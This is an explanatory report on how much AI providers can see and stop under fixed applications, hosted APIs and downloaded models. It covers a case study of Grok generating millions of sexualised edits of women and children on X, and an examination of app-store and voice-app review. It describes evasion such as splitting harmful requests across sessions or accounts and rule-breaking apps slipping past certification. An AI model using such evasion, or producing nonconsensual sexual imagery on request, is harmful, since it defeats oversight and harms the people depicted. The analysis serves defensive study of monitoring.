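# Fixed AI applications and general AI platforms: what the provider can see, and what it can stop

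## What a provider can see and stop under each kind of deployment

Some companies sell a finished AI product that does one job, such as reading invoices or editing photographs. Others sell a general model and let customers decide what to build on it. The choice matters for safety because much misuse comes to light only after release, when a company can respond only to what it can observe and only with the controls it has kept.

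The provider is the company that runs or supplies the model, store or cloud service. A customer is a business, developer or government that buys access from the provider and may build products on it. The end user is the person who uses the finished product. Sometimes a provider sells directly to end users, with no customer in between.

A fixed application is a finished product whose maker sets the task, the interface and the permitted inputs. With an invoice reader, for example, an accounts clerk uploads a scanned bill, and the software returns the supplier's name, the date and the amount due. The clerk cannot ask it for anything else. A general platform is a service, such as a cloud, on which customers decide what to build and run. The most familiar kind in AI is a model API, an interface through which a customer's software, whether built for tutoring or for fraud, sends requests to the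 provider's model and receives answers.

Many services fall between these two. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) examines the ready-made services that Amazon, Microsoft and Google sold for translation, speech, object recognition and faces. Each service does one fixed task, but customers build it into their own systems. One customer may use object recognition to run a warehouse and another to support video surveillance, and the model performs the same task for both.

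### How narrow the product is, and who runs it

Discussions of AI release often merge the question of how narrow a product is with the question of whose machines it runs on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for instance, arranges the release options on a single scale of access. Near the closed end are models that people can reach only through a particular application, with the image generator Midjourney as the example. Further along are models that customers' software can use through an API, then models that customers can also retrain, and then models whose weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. The scale works well for comparing degrees of access to a model. However, a company can hand over a copy of a narrow product just as it can hand over a general model, and the scale makes it easy to assume that a narrow product stays on the company's own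 machines.

Taking the two questions separately gives four combinations.

| | Narrow product | General product |
|---|---|---|
| **Hosted** (runs on the provider's servers) | An invoice reader that customers use over the internet. Every document passes through the provider's systems, and the provider can change or end the service. | A model API. Every request passes through the provider's systems, but the requests may concern anything. |
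| **Handed over** (runs on the customer's machines) | An invoice reader installed on the customer's own computers. The maker may see nothing after delivery, though the product still does only one job. | A downloaded general model. The developer sees nothing, and the customer can put the model to any use and alter it. |

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are handed over and general.

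The invoice reader shows why the two questions need separate answers. Microsoft sells one as part of its Document Intelligence service. Customers can call it over the internet or run it themselves in a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Microsoft's *Containers in disconnected (offline) environments* describes the arrangement for customers who want no link to the cloud. The customer applies for access, buys a plan at a fixed fee, downloads the container and connects once to fetch a licence file. After that, the reader runs offline. It writes usage records to storage that the customer controls, and these show how much the customer processed but not what the documents contained. The container stops running when the licence file expires, but until then Microsoft has no connection through which to look at an invoice or switch the reader off.

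A provider can see far more when it runs a general model on its own servers. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these may include prompts and answers. It can therefore hold a month of a customer's requests to a general model, while Microsoft holds an application form and a licence date for its offline invoice reader. An invoice reader is of little use for most crimes, but its narrow purpose does not let the provider see how it is used. Other narrow products can do more harm. Microsoft also offers speech-to-text and text translation in offline containers, and both have obvious uses in surveillance.

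Edge deployment means running a model on equipment the customer controls instead of on the provider's servers. Customers have ordinary reasons to want this, such as data that is not allowed to leave the building, and armed forces have additional reasons.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (2022), by Toby Shevlane at the University of Oxford, made an early case for keeping a model on its provider's servers. AI developers were then debating which research results to publish. Shevlane thought they were overlooking the fact that a trained model is a tool as well as a file that people can copy and inspect. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file, much as a keycard lets a visitor into certain rooms of a building.

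Shevlane defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent the user from getting around the use controls by altering the system or building another like it. Without modification controls, a user who has the weights can retrain the model to remove any restraint the developer put in.

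Shevlane's example of the alternative is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published in 2019. Its answers were often offensive, so the researchers released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could get no text unless they found a substitute for that code online, which gave them the whole chatbot. Withholding the code did not let the researchers allow good uses while blocking bad ones. A developer also cannot take information back after releasing it, or stop recipients from passing it on.

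A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch how people use it, block those who break the rules, change the rules, and retract a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane's main case was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Outsiders could reach it only through a website and an API, and OpenAI had to approve the applications they built. Shevlane found only partial substitutes for these controls when copies run on users' machines. A developer can encrypt the weights, disguise the model's structure, or make the model so sensitive that retraining ruins it. He called this "an uphill struggle", and none of these methods lets the developer monitor use directly. Some products still have to run locally, such as self-driving cars, which cannot count on a good connection.

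One objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in the outcome. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. This reply depends on someone outside the company setting those terms, which was only a proposal in 2022. He added that free distribution lets each user use a technology but gives them no say over how others use it. Shevlane also describes only what a host can do. Only the record of particular cases can show whether a host monitors use and acts on what it finds.

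### What a provider can see

Visibility is what the provider can observe about content, purpose, identity, and the links between requests. A provider may be able to see one of these without the others.

Content means the inputs users send and the outputs they get back. Javadi and colleagues listed what the host of an AI service could record: the time, size and origin of each request, the text or image sent, the answer returned, and by-products such as the numerical encoding of a face. Providers already hold some of this because they bill by the request. Whether they hold the rest depends on data retention, which means keeping prompts and answers for a set time so that staff or software can examine them later. Under zero data retention, the provider keeps neither once it has processed a request. Software can still check each request as it passes, but investigators have no text to read afterwards.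 Retention can also vary within one company's products. OpenAI's 30-day default covers most of its API, but the company lists no such retention for transcribing or translating audio.

Hosting does not guarantee that a provider can see content either. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish customers who use a model served by a cloud company from those who rent its hardware to run their own model. When the company serves the model, software could in principle screen the traffic and keep only the logs flagged by a precise first check. When customers rent hardware, Goemans and colleagues think monitoring content might need advances in confidential computing (techniques for processing data while keeping it hidden from the owner of the machine). Even then, they doubt that monitoring at the necessary scale would be legally and commercially viable.

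Purpose is harder to observe than content. A provider can read a request to count the people in a photograph without learning whether the answer will go to a shop manager or a secret police force. It can ask the customer about the purpose or infer it from patterns of use. Javadi and colleagues suggested, for example, that a high rate of requests to a face service might point to surveillance of a whole population, though they said such patterns only indicate possible misuse. The provider of a fixed application knows the task in advance, which helps a good deal, but the same task can serve different purposes.

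The provider normally knows the identity of its customer, who has an account and pays a bill, but it may know nothing about the end users. The Center for American Progress, in *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024), gave the example of My AI, a chatbot in Snapchat that ran on OpenAI's technology. People who saw a bad answer in ChatGPT could report it to OpenAI, but people who saw one in My AI reported it to Snapchat. OpenAI did not require its customers to pass such reports on, and the Center pointed out that a customer who was breaking OpenAI's rules had no incentive to pass them on.

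API providers have since partly remedied this by letting customers attach a scrambled code to each request that stands for one end user without revealing a name. OpenAI recommends these codes for products that individuals use but does not require them, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* also leaves the choice to the customer. When a customer does send the codes, the provider may be able to tell that two requests came from the same person without knowing who that person is.

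Links between requests matter because some misuse can't be seen in any single request. A person who wants forbidden instructions can split the question into harmless pieces or spread it over several accounts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that harmful intentions often become clear only when several interactions are viewed together, and that the company's existing checks for customers with zero data retention examined each interaction separately. Finding such misuse by examining many requests or accounts together is called detection across sessions. It requires some form of memory, and identifiers make it much easier.

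### What a provider can stop

Control is what the provider can change or stop after release, and how precisely it can do so. Its five forms differ in how much they disrupt people who have done nothing wrong.

Refusing means turning down a customer, a purpose or a single request. App stores refuse apps through review before publication. Microsoft refuses when it declines a request for an offline container, which it says will not run without an approved subscription. Refusal is one of the few controls that still work when a provider hands over a copy, because the provider uses it before the copy leaves.

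Filtering blocks particular inputs, answers or features but leaves the service running. It usually relies on a classifier, an automated system that labels a request or an answer as acceptable or suspect. Providers also set cruder limits. Javadi and colleagues noted that, by 2020, Amazon detected no more than 100 faces in any one image and Microsoft capped the rate of requests to its face service.

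A provider can suspend access for a customer, a user or an application, but it can suspend a single user only if it can tell users apart. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes what happens when traffic to its most capable models for cybersecurity work looks suspicious beyond a set threshold. If the customer has not supplied a code for each end user, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the person concerned, after human review and warnings. A provider that cannot tell end users apart must therefore either tolerate one person's misuse or shut out everyone who uses the same product. Even when there are codes, the customer assigns them, so a block on one person stops working if the customer gives that person a new code.

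A provider that hosts the model can update it or its safeguards once for all customers. With a container, the customer decides whether to update and can keep the old version. Microsoft lists this control over model updates among the advantages of containers.

Withdrawing removes a model or a capability altogether. It is the least selective of the five and the most disruptive, because customers may have come to depend on what is withdrawn. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) therefore proposes that developers prepare a range of smaller measures in advance: limits on particular users, frequency of use, features or high-stakes applications, with shutdown as the last resort. The paper is about models that users reach through an interface, and it describes the same restrictions as largely unenforceable for open-source models.

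*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) also concludes that once someone has downloaded a model, the developer loses every power a host would have over that copy, including monitoring, rate limits, revoking access and discontinuing the model. Developers still have some weaker options. They can mark the weights so that investigators can recognise a copy, or work out which model a modified version descends from. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a determined person can defeat both methods, though they make anonymous misuse harder. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer has to discover a breach and then act on it. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) judges that such licences may be relatively weak for that reason.

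Customers can also impose limits themselves by building a narrow application on a general platform. Shevlane described a mathematics chatbot made from GPT-3. The customer's software placed each question in a template with a few sample exchanges, including one in which the bot declined a question about an American election, in the hope that the model would follow the pattern. Anthropic similarly recommends that its customers restrict end users to a limited set of prompts or a fixed body of documents. The result looks like a fixed application to the end user, but the provider still runs a general platform, and the application stays narrow only as long as the customer maintains the restrictions. Shevlane thought the provider could in theory notice a chatbot becoming more open-ended than its maker had promised, since the prompts pass through the provider's servers, but this requires someone to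 check them.

### Why uniform traffic makes misuse easier to find

When the provider hosts the product, detection is easier if the application is narrow. An invented example can show how this follows from the arithmetic of rare events.

Suppose a general platform receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Of the day's 10,089 alerts, only 90, or about 0.9%, are for harmful requests.

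Now suppose a fixed application receives the same number of requests, including the same 100 harmful ones, and the classifier again flags 90 of them. The application's ordinary traffic is so uniform that the classifier raises a false alarm on only 0.01% of harmless requests, or about 100 in total.

| Invented example, one day | General platform | Fixed application |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
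| False alarms | 9,999 | about 100 |
| Total alerts | 10,089 | about 190 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 0.9% | about 47% |

If a reviewer needs two minutes for each alert, the general platform's alerts take about 336 hours of work a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. One person can review the fixed application's alerts in a little over six hours. In practice, the platform's provider will either raise the alert threshold and miss more of the harm, or let software act on alerts that are nearly all wrong.

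*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on tools for predicting violent crime, gives the general rule behind these figures. A tool's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful cases it flags divided by the share of harmless cases it flags. For at least half of the flags to be right, this ratio must be at least the number of harmless cases for each harmful one. When 1% of cases are harmful, the ratio has to reach 99. In the invented example, harm is a hundred times rarer, so the ratio would have to reach 9,999. The general platform's classifier has a ratio of 90 (90% divided by 1%). The fixed application's classifier has a ratio of 9,000, so just under half of its alerts are right.

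Published test scores can hide the problem. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, the general platform's classifier would be right in about 99% of its alerts. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial safety filter in English, Ukrainian and a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, therefore also gives results for assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, all far above the rate in the example.

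The hundredfold fall in false alarms is an assumption, chosen to show the size of the effect. We can expect some fall because nearly everything that reaches an invoice reader looks like an invoice, so a photograph of a passport stands out. A general model receives crime fiction and chemistry homework, some of which resembles harmful use. OpenAI warns customers that its cybersecurity checks may flag legitimate research and defensive work. The example also holds the amount of harm constant, but it would vary between real products. An invoice reader would attract less misuse than a general model, and an image editor might attract a great deal.

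Uniform traffic helps a provider detect misuse only when the misuse looks different from ordinary use. Suppose a security agency records telephone calls unlawfully and sends them to a translation service. The service receives speech and returns text, as it does for a broadcaster or a hospital. The request is wrong because of how the agency obtained the recordings, which the audio may not reveal. A classifier tuned to unusual inputs would then miss it, however few false alarms it raises. A general model does no better if the agency asks it only to translate. A high volume of requests might arouse suspicion, but a call centre also sends many requests. In this case the provider needs to know the purpose of the translation, and it has to learn that from the customer or from someone outside.

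O'Brien and colleagues imagined a case in which outsiders supply the first warning. A company relaxes a limit on how many prompts customers may send each hour, and agents built on its model go on to run a campaign to destabilise a small country. Investigative journalists uncover it, and the company's security team learns of it from the press. The company restores the limit for everyone except customers approved in advance, such as emergency services, and needs several months to identify those responsible and tighten its rules before it can lift the limit again. The scenario is fictional, but its stages recur in real incidents, and they suggest five questions to put to each one:

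1. What was visible to the provider: the content, the purpose, the identity of the users, the links between requests?
2. Who noticed the problem first?
3. What could the provider stop, and how precisely?
4. How fast did it act?
5. What continued afterwards?

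## Grok's image editing on X: a fixed tool run entirely by its maker

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok and also owned X, the social network formerly called Twitter. When X users began undressing photographs of women and children with Grok in December 2025, one company ran the model, the editing feature and the site where the results appeared. No customer stood between xAI and the people misusing its product. If full visibility and full control lead to a fast response, the response here should have been fast.

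A user could edit an image on X with one click, or reply to someone's photo, tag the Grok account and type the change they wanted. The account then posted the altered picture publicly. Grok also had its own app and website, where people could make images in private. The tool did one job, but users described the edit in their own words, so it was much less restricted than an invoice reader.

### The surge and the first warnings

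Use of the feature rose sharply on 29 December, shortly after Musk announced one-click editing, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). On 31 December Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted 311,762 images from the Grok account in the nine days before that post and more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

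Outsiders noticed within days. Indicator reported that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-made content, identified roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December. On 2 January, a researcher at the organisation AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images and 50,000 posts that tagged its account. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) presented the results three days later. French ministers reported X to prosecutors, India demanded that X remove obscene material, and the British media regulator Ofcom urgently contacted X and xAI. By 7 January, xAI had still not announced even a partial suspension of the feature (Zeale, 2026).

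It is harder to establish when the company itself knew of the problem. On 4 January, X's official safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, so the company knew by then at the latest. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post from the Grok account on 3 January about "lapses in safeguards", but this is weaker evidence because the chatbot writes that account's posts. Belanger (2026), in *X's half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn't block free image editing*, criticised news outlets for treating Grok as a company spokesperson.

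### How many images

Three groups examined large samples of the images that Grok posted on X.

| Source | Sample | Period | Result | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, not exhaustive | 25 December to 1 January | 53% showed people in minimal attire | None stated; a manual check of 100 images agreed |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images | 1 to 7 January | At least 41% sexualised women, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million images over nine days | None stated; reporters checked a selection by hand |
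| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, drawn at random from 4.6 million | 29 December to 8 January | 65% sexualised people of any age or sex, or about 3 million | About 0.7 percentage points from sampling alone, calculated from the sample size |

The sampling error in the last row is only about 30,000 images either way, but errors by the software that sorted the images could matter more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate reports an F1 score of 95% for the software. An F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that are sexualised) and recall (the share of sexualised images that are flagged). Software with 92% precision and 98% recall would get about that score and overstate the total by nearly 200,000 images. The estimate for children, about 23,000 images, is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives it a range of roughly 19,000 to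 28,000.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how terms are defined. The Center counted any photorealistic person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. It did not collect the prompts or the original photographs, so it could not tell how many of its 3 million images were nonconsensual or how many showed people who were already wearing a bikini. In a much smaller sample of about 500 posts, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin found that nearly three-quarters were requests for nonconsensual images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, The Guardian reported.

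The independent researcher Genevieve Oh studied a single 24-hour period and put the sexualised share at 85%, according to TechSpot (2026). Estimates range from 41% to 85% depending on method and dates, but even the lowest makes sexualised images a main use of the tool.

### What xAI could see

xAI's servers received every prompt and photograph and produced every result, and X's systems held the account behind each request. Bouchaud had access only to public posts and used Google's Gemini, a general-purpose model, to sort the images. xAI could have run the same check on its complete records on any day of the surge.

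Such a check would have avoided the high share of false alarms that rare misuse causes. In the earlier invented example, the general platform's classifier had a 1% false-alarm rate, and fewer than 1% of its alerts were correct. If 41% of images are sexualised, about 98% of the same classifier's alerts for them would be correct.

For sexualised images of children, which made up about 0.5% of the Center's sample, roughly 31% of the alerts would be right. Reviewing about 6,000 alerts a day, at two minutes each, would take 25 people. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. A team that small could not have reviewed the alerts, but software could have blocked every flagged image automatically, wrongly refusing about 4,000 of some 418,000 images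 a day.

Consent is harder to detect, because a bikini picture is not in itself evidence of abuse. Bouchaud found that 95% of the posts tagging Grok were replies, and that 97.5% of those were replies to someone else's post. These figures include people who only asked Grok a question. X could see which account had posted a photo and which had requested the edit, so it could have refused changes to clothing when the two differed. Users could have got round this by posting someone else's photo themselves, but it would have stopped the pattern Bouchaud describes, in which teenagers posted pictures of themselves and men in the replies asked Grok to undress them.

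### What xAI restricted, and where

X first responded by limiting image generation and editing through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues date this restriction to 8 January, while most other accounts date it to 9 January. The number of images then fell sharply. Payment leaves a record of who is making a request, which may have deterred some people. But subscribers could still use Grok to undress strangers in photos, and Belanger found that the paywall did not block free editing. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the separate Grok app still let people make images without a subscription.

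On 14 January xAI said it had stopped the Grok account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would block the generation of such images in countries where they are illegal, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026) reported. Only the editing rule therefore applied worldwide. The block on generating new images covered the United Kingdom. On the same day Musk asked on X whether anyone could "actually break Grok image moderation".

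The Verge reported that people in the United Kingdom could still undress images of real women through X's mobile apps or the websites, using free accounts, according to TechSpot (2026). A week later, Conger and colleagues found that the Grok account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's own app and website had no such limits, so users could still make sexual images there in private.

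Ten days passed between the safety account's warning and the block on bikini edits. At the Center's average rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok made about 1.1 million of them from 5 to 8 January alone. Yet xAI could make each restriction centrally, without any customer's cooperation, and it could have switched off image editing while it worked on a narrower rule.

Removing the existing images took even longer. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still public on X, Holyrood reported. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that even after X removed a post, the image stayed available at its direct address. In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes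 sexuels non consentis* (2026). Those images might have been old, but in September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026).

### xAI's explanation

After Oregon and Virginia sued in November 2026, the company blamed its users, saying that people who tried to make sexual images of minors had knowingly broken its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also said it had "acted promptly" to tighten protections meant to block explicit images of minors or real people. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the statement and adds that xAI sued an individual user in July. Musk has denied knowing that Grok ever produced "any naked underage images" (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor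 alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*).

This account may fit some of the explicit images, but it does not fit the bikini edits. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that Grok usually refused requests for nudity but agreed to show the people in photographs in revealing clothes. One request Bouchaud recorded, "put her in a tiny black bikini", was posted under a teenager's picture of herself, and Grok produced the image. The user did not circumvent anything, because the system allowed the edit until 14 January. Musk's denial concerns nakedness, so it does not cover such images either.

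Courts are now considering why the system allowed the images. Virginia alleges that the company saw weaker safeguards as a chance to profit. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, though he did not mention the images. This is consistent with a commercial motive but does not prove one. Understaffing could explain the weak safeguards at launch, but it is a poor explanation for leaving the feature on after 4 January, since switching it off would have needed few people.

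xAI also made little use of what it knew about individual offenders. It reports AI-made abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. According to Harrison Dupré, the centre says that the reports almost always lack key information and that more than 90% of them are unusable as a result.

### Regulators and app stores

Malaysia and other countries banned Grok, and some lifted their bans after xAI introduced safety measures, according to a machine-written entry in the OECD's incident database. The bans were the quickest official action, and the large investigations have taken far longer.

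Ofcom opened its case on 12 January and kept it open after the restrictions of 14 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, gives no findings on whether X broke the law. That day, Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties over illegal content. It had separately found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, and X fixed this as soon as Ofcom raised it.

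The British case also leaves out xAI's own service, where the January restrictions did not apply. In February Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornographic material. Ofcom can still pursue X over what appears on the network.

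The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok. It had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok. Brussels Signal (2026) reported that the Commission had earlier ordered X to keep its internal records on Grok until at least the end of 2026. Those records could show when staff recognised the problem and who decided to leave the feature running.

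Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* also describes calls for app stores to remove the apps. Apple and Google, which run the two main stores, would find it simpler to remove a well-known app than to catch deepfake apps that disguise their purpose. Removal would have stopped new downloads but left Grok's website and existing copies of the app working. The app was still generating sexual images on 22 January, when Conger and colleagues published their findings.

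### Whether a general platform would have done better

xAI had the means to act sooner and did not use them. It is tempting to conclude that running everything was itself the problem, because the company was policing its own product and its own engagement figures. A provider that finds a customer's app undressing people can suspend the customer and keep its own products running. That is a reasonable argument for separating the two roles, but one company's conduct cannot test it. Other major AI providers applied stricter filters to their own products, according to Brussels Signal, so a provider that runs its own image tool can also restrict it.

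If xAI had instead sold the same model through an API, a customer's app could have sent it a photograph and a request to put the person in a bikini without revealing whose photograph it was or who was asking. xAI could still have refused many of these edits based on the picture and the words, but it could not have linked the person asking to the person pictured.

Outsiders would have seen less as well. They could count Grok's images on X because the account posted them publicly, but even there their access was limited. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into such images. All three large samples came from X and ended by 8 January. None covers the images people made privately on Grok's app and website, before or after the restrictions.

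## App stores: what inspection catches and what it misses

Campaigners who wanted Grok removed from the app stores had to persuade Apple and Google, which neither built the app nor ran the model behind it. Both companies run general platforms for app developers and inspect each app before publication. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, so app inspection has a much longer record than any inspection by AI companies, including OpenAI's checks on the custom chatbots in its GPT Store.

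An app store and a company that hosts a model see different things. The store receives a copy of the app's program, knows which account submitted it and often handles the payments. It does not normally see what passes between the app and the developer's own servers once people are using it. Many apps fetch their text, pictures and AI features from those servers, so the package the store inspected may be missing much of what users see.

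### How the stores inspect an app

Inspection begins with the developer. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company rejected more than 138,000 applications for developer accounts in 2025. Google has required Play store developers to verify their identity since 2023, according to SC Media. Identity checks make it harder for developers to return under another name after the store closes their accounts, but they can't show whether an app is harmless.

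Apple's software then scans the app itself for malicious patterns, measures how closely it resembles other apps, and flags suspicious changes in updates. Human reviewers concentrate on the cases that need judgment. Apple reviews updates as well as new apps. It also checks the unfinished versions that developers send to volunteers for testing, and blocked more than 2.5 million of those in 2025. Google runs over 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, uses generative AI models to help its human reviewers, and keeps checking apps after publication.

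If a published app breaks the rules, the store can remove it, which stops new downloads. It can also close the developer's account, which takes down everything that developer has published.

On Android, Google can act on apps already installed on people's phones through Play Protect, the built-in security software. Play Protect scans each device daily and covers all its apps, wherever they came from. According to Google's *On-device protections*, it automatically removes the most harmful apps and disables less harmful ones, which the user can switch back on. It can also stop an installation before it finishes, and in 2025 it blocked 266 million risky attempts to install apps from outside the store.

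This is a stronger control than removing a listing, but Google designed it for malware, which its *Malware Policy* defines as code that could put a user, a user's data or a device at risk. An app that undresses people in photographs may do nothing to the phone or its owner. It harms the person in the picture, who may never have installed the app and whom the definition does not obviously cover.

### What the annual figures count

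Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* gives detailed figures, and AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* gives those for the year before. Google publishes less. Its 2025 summary gives the number of apps it kept out and accounts it banned, but not how many apps were submitted or how many published apps it removed. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* compares Google's numbers with earlier ones.

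| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple: submissions reviewed | 7.77 million | 9,100,620 |
| Apple: submissions rejected | 1.93 million | 2,093,244 |
| Apple: published apps removed | 82,509 | 166,899 |
| Apple: developer accounts terminated | 146,747 | 193,035 |
| Google: apps kept out of the store | 2.36 million | over 1.75 million |
| Google: developer accounts banned | 158,000 | over 80,000 |

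Apple rejected 23% of submissions in 2025, but most of the rejected submissions were probably not attempts to do harm. About 1.35 million rejections cited the performance section of Apple's rules, which covers problems such as crashes and unfinished apps, while only 151,159 cited the safety section. Developers can correct an app and resubmit it, and Apple approved 387,087 submissions after an earlier rejection.

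Apple removed 90,608 apps for fraud, up from 38,315 in 2024, and 72,271 as part of an ongoing effort to clear out outdated software. It removed only 360 under its rule on sexual and pornographic content, though it may have recorded disguised pornographic apps as fraud.

Every app that Apple removes has already passed its inspection. Apple removes some because they are old, but nearly 59,000 of those removed in 2025 had changed after approval to defraud people, such as by turning from a calculator or puzzle game into something else. Apple calls this bait-and-switch, and it accounts for about 62% of the year's removals, excluding old apps. Apple also rejected more than 22,000 submissions because they contained hidden or undocumented features.

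None of these numbers gives a detection rate, which is the share of existing violations that a store finds. A store that finds 60,000 disguised apps in a year has caught 91% of the disguised apps if it missed 6,000, but only half if it missed 60,000. Its annual report would be the same in both cases, because the store can't count the apps it missed.

Year-to-year changes in these counts are also hard to interpret. Apple's removals for fraud more than doubled, which could mean more fraud, better detection or both. Google kept out about a quarter fewer apps than in 2024 and banned about half as many developers. It presents the drop as a sign that its defences discourage offenders, which may be right, but weaker detection would also have lowered the numbers.

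### Malware inside and outside Google's store

Google has tried to show the value of its checks by comparing its store with other sources of apps. In August 2025, Google (2025) announced that it had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources", such as web browsers and messaging apps, than on Google Play. Sideloading means installing an app without using a store. By March 2026 the figure had risen to over 90 times, according to Google's *Android developer verification* (2026).

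Neither announcement specifies whether the comparison counts apps, installations or infected devices, and the choice can change the result a great deal. An older Google report did define its measure, as the share of devices with a potentially harmful app. In 2018, that share was 0.08% for devices that used only Google Play and eight times as high, or about 0.64%, for devices that also installed apps from elsewhere.

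Researchers at NortonLifeLock, a security company, and the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid counted installations instead. They examined 12 million Android devices over four months in 2019 and found that 67.2% of malicious installations came through Google Play, NDTV reported. The researchers attributed this to Google Play's huge number of downloads and thought its defences mostly worked. A store can therefore be safer than other sources and still account for most malicious installations. These figures are too old to describe Android today, but they show why a ratio is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted.

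Google also has an interest in the result, since it published both ratios to support a new requirement that developers verify their identity with Google even if they never use its store. The requirement took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and Google plans to extend it worldwide from 2027. Users can still install unregistered apps, but doing so takes more work.

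The comparison may still be correct, and the 2018 figures, which also come from Google, are consistent with it. But apps on Google Play have already passed Google's checks. If Google used similar checks to count malware, the store's total would leave out any malware those checks cannot recognise.

### Testing reviewers with known violations

Measuring a detection rate requires submitting apps that break the rules and counting how many get through. Cheng, Wilson and colleagues did this in *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (2020) with voice apps for Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant. Outside developers could add such apps, for example to tell stories or answer questions, but each had to pass Amazon's or Google's certification before the public could use it.

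Between April 2019 and July 2020, the team at Clemson University wrote apps that broke 55 content and privacy rules. Some gave false information or carried forbidden advertising, and others asked children for personal details.

| | Submitted | Certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa, general | 115 | 115 | 100% |
| Alexa, for children | 119 | 119 | 100% |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 | 52% |
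| Google, for children | 180 | 44 | 24% |

Amazon certified 193 of the 234 rule-breaking apps on the first attempt. It rejected 32 for privacy violations and nine for interface problems. The researchers revised these 41 apps but left the violations in, and Amazon certified 38 on the second submission and the last three after further attempts. Google certified 148 of 381 apps and rejected the other 233, about 61%, however often the researchers resubmitted them.

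The violations were not especially hard to find, since many of the apps gave the forbidden question or statement in their first reply. The researchers concluded that testers usually tried fewer than three responses and relied heavily on what developers declared about their own apps. One children's app asked for the user's full name, though its developer had stated on a form that it didn't collect personal information. Amazon's testers, or its testing software, entered full names and still certified the app. On another occasion, the team submitted 20 apps, each breaking a different rule, from one account within ten minutes, and Amazon approved all of them the same day.

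The results also varied between attempts. Amazon twice rejected an app containing hate speech, giving a different explanation each time, then certified it on the third submission even though the content was the same.

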